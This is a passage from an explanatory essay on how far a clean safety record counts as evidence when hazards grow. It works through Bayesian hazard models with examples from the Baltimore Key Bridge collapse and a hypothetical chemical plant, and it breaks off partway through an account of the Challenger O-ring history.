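# What a clean safety record is worth when the danger is changing

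## How an event-free record counts as evidence

An event-free record is a period in which a particular catastrophe has not happened, such as years without a meltdown or a series of flights without a crash. People rely on such records when they license machines, price insurance and decide which risks to stop worrying about. A long record is evidence that the danger is smaller than one would otherwise think. The strength of this evidence depends on how rare the catastrophe would be anyway and on whether the danger stayed the same throughout the period.

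The Francis Scott Key Bridge in Baltimore had a record of this kind. It opened on March 23, 1977, and for 47 years no ship brought it down. Inspectors found its structure in satisfactory condition in March 2021 and again in May 2023, according to *Safeguarding Bridges from Vessel Strikes* (2025), an interim report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents. On March 26, 2024, the containership *Dali* lost power and struck one of the bridge's two main piers. Much of the bridge fell into the river, and six highway workers died.

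Suppose someone had asked, the day before the collapse, how likely a ship was to bring the bridge down in the coming year. How should 47 years without a collapse have affected the answer?

The NTSB later calculated the risk by other means, and its final report, *Contact of Containership Dali with Francis Scott Key Bridge* (2025), puts the chance of such a collapse at 0.002921 a year, or about 1 in 342. AASHTO, the association of state highway officials that writes the design guidance, accepts no more than 1 in 10,000 for a bridge of that importance, so the Key Bridge's risk was almost thirty times the limit. The bridge's owner, the Maryland Transportation Authority, had never done the calculation, and no rule required it to.

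### Hazard, exposure and the likelihood ratio

The NTSB's figure is a hazard rate, usually written λ, which is the chance per unit of time that the event happens now, given that it has not happened yet.

A hazard rate nearly always depends on the amount of risky activity, or exposure. For a bridge that ships could hit, the exposure is ship traffic. AASHTO's method starts with the number of vessels passing under the bridge, then accounts for the chances that a vessel goes off course, that an off-course vessel hits a pier, and that the hit causes a collapse, as well as for any pier protection. The NTSB counted 3,775 transits between the main piers in 2023. Dividing the yearly hazard by that number gives very roughly one collapse per 1.3 million transits.

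The remaining terms come from Bayesian reasoning, the standard account of how to revise a probability in light of evidence. The prior is the probability an observer gives a hypothesis before taking the record into account, and the posterior is the probability afterwards. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the observed record under one hypothesis divided by its probability under the rival hypothesis. The posterior odds equal the prior odds multiplied by this ratio, so a ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

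### What quiet years can rule out

The simplest assumption is that λ never changes. If we divide t years into many short slices, each with the same tiny chance of disaster, the chance of getting through all of them is e^(−λt), where e is about 2.718.

Suppose a dam has stood for forty years without failing. An engineer thinks either the dam is sound, with a hazard of 1 in 1,000 a year, or its foundation has a flaw and the hazard is 1 in 20 a year. Before looking at the record, she gives each hypothesis a probability of 50%. A sound dam would survive forty years with probability e^(−0.04), about 0.96, and a flawed one with probability e^(−2), about 0.14. The likelihood ratio is about 7 in favour of soundness, so her probability of a flaw drops from 50% to 12%.

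That is progress, though less than it looks. If she averages the two hazard rates, weighting each by its posterior probability, she gets about 0.7% a year, down from 2.6% before the update. That is still seven times the hazard of a sound dam, and most of it comes from the flaw she now thinks unlikely.

If the flaw is milder and makes the dam only five times as dangerous, with a hazard of 1 in 200 a year, a flawed dam survives forty years with probability 0.82. The likelihood ratio falls to less than 1.2, and forty years without a failure lower her probability of a flaw only from 50% to 46%.

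Everything turns on the product λt. If it is well above 1, a quiet record would be a surprise, and the observer can more or less discard the hypothesis. If it is well below 1, a quiet record is just what one would expect, and all such hypotheses look alike. The dividing line falls around a hazard of 1/t. For the Key Bridge's 47 years:

| Constant hazard rate | Chance of 47 quiet years |
|---|---|
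| 1 in 10 a year | 0.9% |
| 1 in 20 a year | 9.5% |
| 1 in 47 a year | 37% |
| 1 in 342 a year (NTSB's figure for the bridge) | 87% |
| 1 in 1,000 a year (AASHTO's limit for ordinary bridges) | 95% |
| 1 in 10,000 a year (AASHTO's limit for critical bridges) | 99.5% |

The probability of an event-free record from 1977 to 2024 was 0.995 under the hazard the bridge was supposed to have and 0.872 under the hazard it apparently had, which gives a likelihood ratio of 1.14. Someone who thought the two hazards equally probable in 1977 should have given the acceptable one a probability of about 53% by 2024. A likelihood ratio of 20 would have taken more than a thousand event-free years.

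Doctors have the same problem with complications that nobody has seen yet. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, a note aimed at surgeons, recommends a shortcut that the statistician Hanley published in 1983. If none of n patients has suffered the complication, one can be 95% confident that its chance is at most 3 in n. The 3 comes from the fact that e^(−3) is about 0.05. Applied to the bridge, this "rule of three" gives a ceiling of 3 in 47, or about 1 in 16 a year. Lowering the ceiling to AASHTO's 1 in 10,000 would take 30,000 event-free years.

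An upper bound causes trouble when people use it as an estimate. The NTSB found 68 other bridges, most of them decades old, that ocean-going ships frequent and that had no up-to-date assessment. A planner who put the risk for each at 1 in 16 a year would have to plan for about four collapses annually, which is absurd. Winkler, Smith and Fryback warn in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* that cautious upper bounds can backfire when they are used in a further calculation or decision. They also object to priors that are meant to assume nothing, because different ones can give conflicting advice. With 47 quiet years and no other information, a prior that treats every yearly chance as equally likely gives an estimate of 1 in 49, while the Jeffreys prior, another standard choice, gives 1 in 96, and nothing in the record favours either. Winkler and his colleagues advise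 analysts to be candid rather than conservative and to put what they know into the prior.

AASHTO's calculation estimates the risk that a ship will bring down a bridge, based on the bridge's geometry, the ships that pass it and the strength of its piers. The NTSB reports that thirteen of the owners it had written to had finished the calculation by November 2025. Eight found that all their bridges were under the limit, and five found at least one over it. All of these bridges were still standing, so their records could not show which ones were over the limit.

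### "Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence"

A clean record is at least weak evidence of safety. People who distrust clean records often say that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence, which is wrong if taken literally. Eliezer Yudkowsky gives the proof in an essay on the site Read the Sequences. Suppose that seeing a collapse would raise your probability that a bridge is dangerous. Your current probability is a weighted average of what it would be after a collapse and what it would be after none. Since the first is above the average, the second must be below it. So seeing no collapse must lower your probability, at least a little.

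How strongly a quiet record counts as evidence of safety depends on d, the chance that the danger, if real, would have shown itself by now. A quiet record has probability 1 − d if the danger is real and close to 1 if it isn't, so the likelihood ratio in favour of safety is about 1/(1 − d). When d is 95%, the ratio is 20, which is strong evidence. For the Key Bridge, d was about 13%, which gives a ratio of about 1.15. When d is zero, the ratio is 1 and the record is no evidence of safety. Yudkowsky's example of weak evidence is a gap in the fossil record, which counts for little because few creatures leave fossils.

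Sober, a philosopher of science who has examined the slogan at length, also defines strength of evidence by the likelihood ratio, and he notes that other measures would need other definitions. The choice matters when people argue about how strong a record is, because the same evidence can lower two observers' suspicions by very different amounts. The dam's ratio of 7 cuts a 50% suspicion to 12%, a drop of 38 points, but it cuts a 1% suspicion to 0.14%, a drop of less than one point.

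Brewer does not accept a purely probabilistic answer. In *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?*, he attacks the view that absence counts as evidence only when finding evidence was highly expected. He argues that scientists who study the deep past seldom expect to find much, yet use absences anyway. He thinks they are entitled to, because an absence helps them investigate auxiliary hypotheses, the side assumptions that connect the main hypothesis to what they should find. I don't think this seriously weakens the graded version above, which sets no threshold and treats an absence as weak evidence when the expectation was low.

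It does suit safety work, though, because most appeals to a clean record assume that "if this were dangerous, we would have seen something by now", and we can check that auxiliary hypothesis.

At the Key Bridge there was something to see. In 1980 the containership *Blue Nagoya* lost its steering about 600 yards away and hit Pier 17, the pier that the *Dali* would hit 44 years later. The fender around the pier stopped the ship, at the cost of the fender and some surface damage to the columns. *Blue Nagoya* had about a tenth of the *Dali*'s displacement. The accident was a precursor, a partial failure that could have become the catastrophe under slightly different conditions, and it showed that ships did go astray there and did reach the pier. The record was blank for collapses and not blank for strikes. (A different problem arises when the catastrophe would also have removed the people keeping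 the record; that belongs with nuclear weapons.)

### Russell's chicken

All the arithmetic so far takes λ to be constant. Bertrand Russell gave the best-known example of how that kind of assumption can fail. In *The Problems of Philosophy* (1912), he describes a chicken whose owner feeds it every day of its life until he wrings its neck. Russell uses the example to show that a pattern may not continue just because it has held so far.

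If every day carries the same risk, the rule of three lets a chicken that has survived a hundred days be 95% confident that the risk is at most 3% a day, and its confidence should grow with each feeding. The hundred days are also strong evidence against a farmer who kills at random one morning in ten. But they cannot distinguish a farmer who keeps the chicken for eggs and will never kill it from one who is fattening it to kill on day 101. Under both hypotheses, a hundred quiet days have a probability of 1, so the likelihood ratio is 1. It would still be 1 after a thousand days if the second farmer had picked day 1,001.

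So the growing confidence came from the assumption that the days were alike, which the feedings could not test. Russell was asking a deeper question, whether experience can justify any expectation about the future. In the same chapter, *On Induction*, he considers the belief that the sun will rise tomorrow. He accepts that an outside body could interfere with the earth's rotation, but he is more interested in whether the laws of motion will still hold. People judging the bridge in Baltimore could take the laws of motion for granted, but they needed to worry about the possibility Russell set aside, that a large body would arrive from outside.

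Russell also insists that probability is always relative to certain data. Someone who has seen only white swans may reasonably expect the next one to be white, but should be less sure if they also know how much colour varies within animal species. The chicken knew only that it had been fed. Knowing what happened to the previous year's chickens would have helped it far more than another month of feedings. The bridge's owner, the Transportation Authority, did have further data. According to the NTSB, its representative said at a harbour safety meeting in March 2006 that the Key Bridge was not designed to withstand contact by a large vessel.

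### Three ways a hazard changes

A hazard can rise because there is more of the same activity. Cargo through the Port of Baltimore grew from 27.6 million metric tons in 2013 to 47.4 million in 2023, an increase of 71.7%. If more cargo means more ships of the same kind, each transit is as safe as before and only the number per year goes up. This is the easiest change to handle, because the observer can count transits instead of years. The old record is still equally good evidence about the risk per transit, but the same number of transits now takes less time.

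A hazard can also rise because the system or its surroundings change. When the Key Bridge opened, the largest containerships were about 700 feet long. The *Dali* was 984 feet long and displaced over 112,000 metric tons, and it hit the pier with more than four times the sideways force the pier could resist. Counting transits does not help here, because a small ship's safe passage in 1985 was little evidence that the pier could withstand a ship like the *Dali*. The likelihood ratio of 1.14 was therefore too high. It applied the hazard of the 2020s to all 47 years, but ships were smaller and fewer in the earlier years, so even this bridge was more likely to stay up then. Correcting for this means giving less weight to the years when the hazard was lower.

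People can also respond to a quiet record by cutting safety margins. Nothing in the NTSB's account suggests that this happened in Baltimore, where the Authority rebuilt the fender to its original design after 1980 and otherwise left the protection unchanged. But the operators of the invented dam might notice that nothing has gone wrong for ten years and let the reservoir stand a metre higher. After another good decade, they might raise it again and halve the inspections. This kind of risk is endogenous, meaning that people produce it by reacting to how safe things seem. It is the worst of the changes for anyone reading a record, because each quiet year is some evidence of safety and also part of the reason the next year is more dangerous. Whether the evidence of safety outweighs the added danger depends on how much margin the operators give up for each quiet year, which a count of quiet years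 doesn't show.

The cases, from the Space Shuttle to the deployment of AI, fall into three groups: those where activity was increasing, those where the system was changing, and those where safety margins were shrinking. Several cases belong to more than one group.

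## Calculating the chance of a first event when the hazard is rising

A year without an event counts as evidence in proportion to the hazard that year. Correcting the Key Bridge's likelihood ratio of 1.14 therefore requires comparing each past year's hazard with today's. The usual method is to split the hazard into two factors, one for its overall size and one for its pattern over time.

### Size and shape

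An analyst can write the hazard at time t as θ·g(t), where g is the hazard's shape over time and θ is an unknown constant that scales it. She assumes g and uses the record to learn about θ. For example, g might equal 1 every year, double every decade or equal the yearly number of ship transits. If she uses ship transits, she is assuming that all transits are equally dangerous, and θ is the danger of one transit.

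The accumulated exposure, G(T), is the sum of g from the start of the record to time T. If g is always 1, G(T) is the number of years. If g counts transits, G(T) is the total number of transits. The chance of no event up to time T is e^(−θG(T)), which is the formula from the dam example with exposure in place of years.

She also needs a prior for θ, and the gamma distribution is a convenient choice. It covers the positive numbers and has two parameters, a and b. Its density at θ is proportional to θ^(a−1)·e^(−bθ), and its mean is a/b. Statisticians often think of a as the number of events already seen and b as the exposure in which they occurred (Kerman 2011, *Neutral noninformative and informative conjugate beta and gamma prior distributions*). Someone who knows of two accidents in 1,000 years of operation at similar sites might start with a = 2 and b = 1,000.

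Bayes' rule multiplies this prior density by the probability of the record. The product is proportional to θ^(a−1)·e^(−(b+G(T))θ), which is another gamma distribution. Its first parameter is still a, because no events occurred, and its second rises from b to b + G(T), because the quiet period added exposure.

The forecast follows from this posterior. If θ were known, the chance of getting through the next h years would be e^(−θ[G(T+h) − G(T)]). Averaging that over the posterior gives

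P(no event in the next h years) = [(b + G(T)) / (b + G(T+h))]^a

Shrinking h to an instant gives the predictive hazard, which is the hazard rate an observer should expect now, averaged over what the record leaves uncertain:

predictive hazard = a·g(T) / (b + G(T))

These formulas come from Jewell's actuarial paper *Bayesians Learn While Waiting* (1978). Jewell wanted insurers and engineers to learn from people still alive and components still working, as well as from those that had died or failed. He combined the gamma prior with what he called the proportional-hazard family, in which an unknown number multiplies a fixed curve. His version also covers several systems that share the same θ, by adding their exposures together. For example, ten dams with the same constant hazard that have each stood for forty years provide 400 dam-years.

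Jewell also found that someone cannot learn more about a single system's remaining life by watching it than from the figures for the whole mixed population. If an engineer starts from survival statistics for plants that have reached the same age as hers, those statistics already account for her plant's survival to that age. Updating on its clean record as well would count the same evidence twice.

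### Eighty quiet years

Suppose a chemical plant has run for eighty years without a major explosion, and nobody has any other useful information about θ. We set a = 1 and b = 0, a common choice justified below. If the hazard is constant, the chance of getting through the next ten years without a major explosion is 80/90, so the chance of an explosion is 11%.

Now suppose the hazard has doubled every ten years and will keep doubling. If the first decade's exposure counts as 1, the eight decades so far add up to 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 128 = 255, and the next decade will add 256. The chance of getting through that decade without an explosion is 255/511, so the chance of an explosion is about 50%. The plant's record and the prior are the same as before, but the next decade now contains slightly more exposure than the previous eight combined.

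Present-level years measure what such a record is worth. They are the length of the record after each past year is weighted by its hazard relative to today's, or G(T)/g(T). An eighty-year record is worth eighty present-level years if the hazard is constant, but about 14.4 if the hazard doubles every ten years. With doubling, the last decade supplies half of that total, and the first forty years supply less than one present-level year. A record that stretched back forever would be worth only slightly more.

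When b = 0, the predictive hazard is a divided by the number of present-level years. This is 1 in 80 a year if the hazard is constant, and 1 in 14.4, or about 7% a year, if it keeps doubling.

Most of the gap between 11% and 50% comes from past growth in the hazard, which makes the record less valuable, and only a little comes from future growth. If the hazard stayed at its present level from today, the next ten years would add ten present-level years to the existing 14.4, and the chance of an explosion would be 10/24.4, or 41%. Freezing the plant at its current size would not make the record more valuable, because its eighty years of operation would still count as 14.4 years at that size.

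The same correction applies to the bridge. Cargo through Baltimore grew by about 5.4% a year, compounded continuously, in the decade to 2023. Suppose, for illustration, that the hazard grew at that rate from the day the bridge opened. The 47 years would then be equivalent to about 17 years at the present hazard level. The likelihood ratio in favour of an acceptable hazard would fall from 1.14 to 1.05, so someone who began 50% confident that the hazard was acceptable would end at 51%.

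### How fast the hazard has to grow

Since g is the rate at which accumulated exposure G grows, g/(b + G) is roughly the fraction by which accumulated exposure is growing each year when b is small. The predictive hazard is a times that fraction.

Under a constant hazard, each new year adds a smaller fraction to the total exposure, and the predictive hazard after t years is a/t. If accumulated exposure grows as a power k of time, the predictive hazard is ak/t. A hazard that rises in a straight line has k = 2, which doubles the constant-hazard estimate, but the estimate still halves whenever the record doubles in length. The same is true for any fixed k, so the actual hazard can rise with the tenth power of time while a well-informed observer's estimate of it falls every year.

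While no event has occurred, the predictive hazard eventually falls if the hazard grows more slowly than exponentially and eventually rises if it grows faster. If the hazard grows exponentially at a constant rate r, accumulated exposure soon grows at rate r as well, and the predictive hazard levels off at a·r however long the record stays clean. This is the case to check wherever people describe growth by its doubling time, as they do with AI.

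The table shows the chance of a first event in the next ten years, with a = 1 and b = 0. In the last row, accumulated exposure is 2^((t/30)²) − 1. This exposure takes about 8 years to double after 40 quiet years, about 5 after 80 and less than 3 after 160.

| Growth of the hazard | After 20 quiet years | After 40 | After 80 | After 160 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 20% | 11% | 6% |
| In a straight line from zero | 56% | 36% | 21% | 11% |
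| Doubling every 10 years | 57% | 52% | 50% | 50% |
| Faster than exponential | 64% | 59% | 73% | 92% |

Ord (2023), in *The Lindy Effect*, finds the same boundary. The Lindy effect is the tendency for things that have lasted longer to have longer futures ahead of them. Ord shows that it can occur without survivors growing tougher, which is a common explanation. He takes a hazard that rises as a power of time, with every scale up to some maximum equally likely. A long record still lengthens the expected future, because it changes what the observer believes about the hazard. The effect disappears when the hazard grows exponentially or faster.

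In the straight-line case, the plant becomes more dangerous each year. The estimated risk still falls, because the observer rules out large values of θ faster than g rises. A safety report could therefore correctly show a lower estimated risk every year, but the decline would not mean that the plant was getting safer.

Jewell came across the exponential case in life insurance. Under Makeham's law, a standard formula for mortality, the hazard of death is a constant plus a part that grows exponentially with age. When he gave people different values of θ, the death rate of the whole group levelled off, and he warned actuaries to use the model with care. *Asymptotic behavior of a general class of mixture failure rates* uses this kind of mixing to explain why death rates level off among the oldest humans. It also cites a similar result for medflies and a mixed sample of miniature light bulbs whose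 failure rate rose and then fell. In those groups the frail members die first and leave the robust ones behind, whereas with a single plant the observer discards the hypotheses that put the hazard high.

The steady 50% in the table assumes that an explosion is possible. Jewell also covers events that may never happen, such as a reply to a survey, and allowing for that possibility can change the answer a great deal. For example, we could start with a 10% probability that the plant can never explode. For the other 90%, setting a = 1 and b to 14.4 years of exposure at the starting level keeps the predictive hazard at 7% a year throughout. A plant that could explode would then have only a 1 in 256 chance of lasting eighty years without an explosion. That record therefore raises the probability that the plant can't explode from 10% to 97%, and the chance of an explosion in the next decade is under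 2%, rather than the 50% in the table.

That result depends heavily on b. If people had expected the hazard to start at only 1 in 10,000 a year, b would be 10,000 years at the starting level, and even a plant that could explode would have had a 73% chance of eighty quiet years. Those quiet years would then raise the probability that the plant can't explode only from 10% to 13%, and the chance of an explosion in the next decade would be about 18%. Whether that probability should start at 10%, or even above zero, depends on the chemistry of the plant, and it should start very low for a tank of flammable liquid.

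### What the prior contributes

The 11% and the 50% both depend on choosing a = 1 and b = 0, so that choice needs defending. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, reach it through a puzzle about two seismologists who have seen no earthquakes for ten years. Both use Laplace's rule of succession, which estimates the chance of an event on the next trial as 1/(n + 2) after n trials without one. The first treats the decade as a single trial and gets a chance of 2/3 that the next decade will also be quiet. The second counts ten yearly trials and gets 11/21, although the answer should not depend on how they divide the decade into trials.

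As the time steps shrink, the answer approaches 1/2. In that limit, the chance of no event in the next h years after T quiet ones is 1/(1 + h/T), which is the formula above with a constant hazard, a = 1 and b = 0. Under this formula, the system has an even chance of lasting another T years. The same result appears in work on failure-free software, where it is derived differently.

Sevilla and Erdil first tried a prior that does not depend on the unit of time, with a density proportional to 1/θ (a = 0 in gamma terms). It works well once there has been an event, but after a quiet record it gives the absurd answer that an event will certainly not happen. Setting a = 1 avoids this by adding one imaginary event to the record. They point out that the imaginary event makes low hazards artificially unlikely, so the rule does badly when there is good reason to expect a long wait and the record is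 still short.

Other standard choices add less than one event. The Jeffreys prior has a = 0.5. Kerman proposes a = 1/3, which he calls neutral because the true rate is then about equally likely to lie above or below the observed one. For the plant, the choice makes this difference:

| Value of a | Chance of an explosion within 10 years, constant hazard | Same, hazard doubling every 10 years |
|---|---|---|
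| 1 | 11% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 6% | 29% |
| 1/3 | 4% | 21% |

Kerman's argument for neutrality applies only when at least one event has been observed. With no events, the observed rate is zero, and the whole posterior lies above it whichever prior one picks. Kerman says the prior's influence is most noticeable in this case, because the result relative to the exposure depends only on the prior. This influence doesn't fade as the record gets longer. After 800 years without an event under a constant hazard, the estimate with a = 1 is still three times the estimate with a = 1/3.

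A longer record without events doesn't make the estimate more precise relative to its size either. In Jewell's formulas, the standard deviation of θ divided by its mean is 1/√a when there have been no events. With a = 1, the standard deviation equals the mean whether the record covers one year or a thousand, and only events reduce the ratio. For the plant with the doubling hazard, the middle 90% of the posterior for today's hazard runs from about 1 in 280 a year to about 1 in 5. The upper end is 3 divided by 14.4, so the surgeons' rule of three still holds if one counts present-level years.

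In the table, the answer changes by a factor of two or three when a changes, and by a factor of about five when the growth assumption changes. The choice of uninformative prior may therefore matter less than whether the plant has been getting more dangerous.

Real information about θ can settle much of this. Suppose engineers have calculated today's hazard as 1 in 1,000 a year, and we treat that calculation as equal in strength to one event in 1,000 present-level years. If the hazard keeps doubling every ten years, the chance of an explosion in the next decade is 1.4%, whether or not we add the 14.4 present-level years of the quiet record. The result now depends almost entirely on the engineers' calculation, so any mistakes in the calculation will affect it.

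### When nobody knows the growth rate

So far the analyst has assumed the growth rate, g. The analyst can't estimate it from a record with no events, because there are no intervals between events to compare. If there had been several explosions, their dates would help, since explosions bunched into recent years suggest a rising hazard. Jewell notes that unless the hazard is constant, the lengths of the intervals between events give information in addition to the number of events.

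Years without an event shift probability towards slower growth, but the predictive hazard can still rise. Take two hypotheses that both start with a hazard of 0.01% a year. Under the first, the hazard stays constant. Under the second, it doubles every ten years and reaches 2.56% a year after eighty years. The probability of eighty years without an event is 99% under the first hypothesis and 69% under the second, so an observer who began at 50% for each should now give the second 41%. Her predictive hazard has still risen from 0.01% to about 1.06% a year, roughly a hundredfold, because the evidence against growth is far too weak to offset the 256-fold increase that growth would have produced by now.

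The direction of the shift also depends on what the hypotheses have in common. Suppose a new inspection had fixed today's hazard at 2.56% a year, and the question was whether it had always been that high or had doubled every decade. Under a constant 2.56%, eighty quiet years have a probability of only 13%. They are about five times as likely under growth, because the hazard would have been low for most of that time, so the record is now evidence for growth. If a team discovers a serious present danger, a long quiet past therefore suggests that the danger is recent.

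An analyst can model a rising hazard without choosing a specific curve by letting it rise in steps of unknown size. *A Hierarchical Bayesian Approach to the Estimation of Monotone Hazard Rates* (Younes, Delampady and colleagues, 2007) does this with a separate gamma prior for the size of each step. The paper applies the method to data that contain failures, such as component tests and records of patients with a liver disease, where the dates of the failures show which steps were large. In a record with no failures, the only evidence the data provide about a step's size is the time that has passed since it began.

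Suppose the plant's hazard may have stepped up at the start of each of its eight decades, and the size of each step has an exponential prior with a mean of 1 percentage point a year. Before looking at the record, the expected hazard in the eighth decade is 8% a year. Eighty years without an explosion lower that to 5.7%. The expected size of the first step falls from 1 point to 0.56, because it has had eighty years in which to cause an explosion. The record provides the least evidence about the latest step, which has had only ten years, so its expected size falls only to 0.91.

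### A hazard that may have jumped

In the extreme case, the hazard rises in a single recent jump. Suppose the plant switched to a new process a year ago, with a 10% probability that the switch raised the annual hazard from 0.1% to 5% and a 90% probability that it changed nothing. The plant has not had an explosion since. The chance of that was 95.1% if the hazard had jumped and 99.9% if it hadn't, so the probability of a jump falls from 10% to 9.6%.

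The long record before the switch doesn't help show whether the new process is dangerous, because eighty quiet years under the old process, or eight hundred, would be equally likely either way. After the first quiet year under the new process, the predictive hazard is 0.57% a year, nearly six times the hazard under the old one. It would take about 49 quiet years to bring the probability of a jump down to 1%. For about the first 35 of those years, most of the predictive hazard comes from the possibility of a jump, even though that is the less likely hypothesis, much as it did for the dam.

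The operators might object that they would have noticed such a large change. They may be right, but then the lower probability of a jump comes from their monitoring, and we can ask what they measured and how often.

The problem is worse if the hazard can jump at any time without anyone knowing. Suppose a permanent jump from 0.1% to 5% a year has a 1% chance of happening in any given year. Each quiet year makes it less likely that the jump has already happened, but also brings another chance of one. These effects balance when the probability of a past jump reaches about 20%. The predictive hazard then settles at about 1.1% a year and stays there however long the quiet lasts, even though the plant is probably still in its safe state.

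### Drifting hazards and ageing records

A long period without failure may be more reassuring if the hazard can fall as well as rise. Ord describes a model, suggested by the essayist Nassim Taleb, in which a system's robustness moves up and down at random and the system fails when its robustness drops below a threshold. If the system has lasted a long time, its robustness is probably well above the threshold. In the long run, the system always has an even chance of lasting another three times its present age. Its predictive hazard is 0.5/t, the same as for a constant hazard with a = 0.5.

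Seismologists have looked for this pattern in real data. According to *Time-Decreasing Hazard and Increasing Time until the Next Earthquake*, the expected wait for the next large earthquake anywhere in the world is about 2 months just after one has struck. If two months pass without another, the expected further wait rises to 2.2 months, and after a year without one it rises to 2.4 months. The paper's intuitive explanation is that a long gap means the system has entered a "drought period". If so, the gap is evidence about the earth's current state.

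A long quiet can mean that the next earthquake is further off, even though stress on a fault builds up until it slips. Sornette and Knopoff, in *The Paradox of the expected Time until the Next Earthquake*, show that this depends on how quickly the probability of very long gaps falls. If it falls more slowly than exponentially, the next earthquake is expected later as the quiet lengthens, and if it falls faster, the next one is expected sooner. Assuming an upper limit on the length of a gap can reverse the result, and a finite catalogue of earthquakes cannot establish whether such a limit exists, because the next gap might exceed it. Sornette and Knopoff call extrapolation to very long gaps "exceedingly dangerous". Someone waiting for a first catastrophe has even less data than a seismologist, because their only gap is still unfinished.

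Analysts who suspect that the hazard has changed, but can't say how, often give old data less weight. A standard method is the power prior, which raises the probability of the old data to some power δ between 0 and 1 before combining it with the new data. Under a constant hazard θ, the probability of t quiet years then changes from e^(−θt) to e^(−θδt), so with δ = 0.25, eighty old years count as twenty. Older years can also be discounted more heavily. If a year's weight halves with every ten years of age, the plant's eighty years count as 14.4, the same as when the hazard doubled every ten years.

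Someone who only discounts the past expects the hazard to stay at its present level and puts the chance of an explosion in the next decade at 41%, compared with 50% for someone who believes the hazard is doubling. Discounting can also mislead when a system has become safer. A past year without an explosion, when the hazard was higher, should then count for more than a year at the present hazard, but discounting counts it for less.

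The main objection to discounting is that the analyst has to choose the rate. If the weight halves every thirty years instead of every ten, the same record is worth about 36 years and the chance of an explosion in the next decade is 22% instead of 41%. The record can't be used to choose between these rates, because it contains no failures to show whether the old years resemble the new ones. An analyst who halves the weight every ten years is judging how fast the plant changes, as is one who assumes a doubling hazard. She could defend that judgement with evidence of how often the plant replaced its equipment, raised its operating pressure or changed its staff, and a critic could check each of those.

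## The Space Shuttle: twenty-four successful launches before Challenger

NASA launched the Space Shuttle 24 times between April 1981 and January 1986, and every crew came home. On the twenty-fifth launch, on 28 January 1986, *Challenger* broke up after 73 seconds and all seven people aboard died. Hot gas had leaked through a joint in one of the two solid-fuel booster rockets.

A count of launches doesn't show how the Shuttle system was changing, but the Rogers Commission, the presidential commission on the Challenger accident, collected evidence that does. The evidence covers what engineers had found after each flight, which parts and procedures they had altered, and which limits managers had relaxed.

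### The joint and its O-rings

Each booster was a stack of steel cases filled with fuel. At the "field joints", where crews connected the cases at the launch site, two rubber O-rings sat in grooves to keep the burning gas in. The primary ring was meant to seal the joint, and the secondary ring was its backup. A layer of putty shielded both from the heat.

Morton Thiokol, which built the Shuttle's booster, had based it on the Air Force's Titan III, one of the most reliable solid rockets ever made. But the Titan's record was a poor guide to the Shuttle's safety because the joints worked differently. The Titan's insulation fitted tightly at the joints, so its O-ring did not normally have to take the full gas pressure, while the Shuttle's rings did. George Morefield, an engineer with another booster contractor, pointed out in 1984 that Titans had flown more than a thousand such joints without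 a failure, but said he still thought the Shuttle's joint was more likely to fail.

The joint had shown signs of trouble before the first flight. In 1977 engineers filled a case with water at about one and a half times the pressure of a firing motor. They expected the metal parts of the joint to press together, but the parts bent away from each other and widened the gap that the rings had to seal. Leon Ray, an engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, wrote that leaving the design alone was "unacceptable". Thiokol doubted that the bending mattered much, and NASA kept the joint.

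In December 1982 Marshall conceded that the secondary ring might not seal once the pressure had built up. It moved the joint from category 1R (the R stands for redundant) to category 1, meaning that a single failure could destroy the Shuttle. NASA's rules required a backup for such a part, so headquarters waived the rule in March 1983, less than a week before the next flight. A committee of the National Academies later audited NASA's reviews of critical parts and found that the written justifications were mostly arguments for keeping a design as it was, with little effort to remove the possible failure.

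### From anomaly to accepted risk

Ships recovered the boosters from the sea after most flights, so engineers could take the joints apart and look at the rings. Nobody had expected hot gas to touch them at all. These are the main episodes in the Rogers Commission's account. (The nozzle joints, at the bottom of each booster, had O-rings too.)

| Flight | Joint temperature | Damage | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
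| STS-2, November 1981 | 70°F | Gas eroded a primary ring in a field joint by 0.053 inch | Nobody raised it at the next flight's readiness review |
| 41-B, February 1984 | 57°F | Erosion in a field joint and a nozzle joint | Managers accepted that some erosion might recur |
| 51-C, January 1985 | 53°F | Gas got past primary rings in both boosters, and heat reached a secondary ring for the first time | Thiokol called the condition "not desirable but … acceptable" |
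| 51-B, April 1985 | 75°F | A primary ring in a nozzle joint never sealed, and gas eroded the secondary ring | Marshall imposed a launch constraint, then waived it for each later flight |
| 61-A, October 1985 | 75°F | Gas got past primary rings in two field joints | Nobody mentioned it at the next top-level review |

After flight 41-B, Thiokol calculated that a jet of gas could erode an O-ring by at most 0.090 inch. In a laboratory test, a ring with 0.095 inch of simulated erosion still sealed. Managers treated the difference, about 5%, as a safety margin and kept flying. Later, on flight 51-B, the erosion reached 0.171 inch, nearly twice the supposed maximum.

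Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster project at Marshall, said the 0.090 figure applied only to rings that sealed, and this ring never had. He and his colleagues blamed the leak test that crews ran after assembling a joint, because at 100 pounds per square inch (psi) the putty could hold the air back and hide a bad seal. A 200 psi test would blow through the putty and expose the bad seal. Sally Ride, an astronaut and member of the Commission, suggested to him that if the analysis of the nozzle joint had been wrong, the similar analysis of the field joint should have been suspect too.

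The stronger leak test also forced air through the putty, leaving holes that focused hot gas on the rings during ignition. Marshall had already raised the test pressure for field joints to 200 psi in early 1984. Inspectors found field-joint damage on one of the nine flights before that change. The Commission's table lists damage on six of the fifteen flights after it, although the Commission's text gives the share as more than half. For nozzle joints, the share of flights with damage rose from 12% to 56% when the test pressure went from 50 to 100 psi, and then to 88% at 200 psi. Both Mulloy and Thiokol's Brian Russell testified that they had known about this side effect.

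The new test pressure changed the system partway through the record. If the pressure affected the danger as strongly as it affected the damage, the first nine launches were weak evidence about the joints NASA was flying in 1985, and the relevant record was closer to fifteen flights than to twenty-four.

The reports grew shorter as the damage became familiar. After 51-C, Thiokol prepared an 18-page analysis that named low temperature as a factor, but the top-level review received a one-page chart that didn't mention temperature. Reviewers checked whether new damage fell within the "data base" of earlier flights, so each safe return with a damaged ring widened the range of damage that counted as normal.

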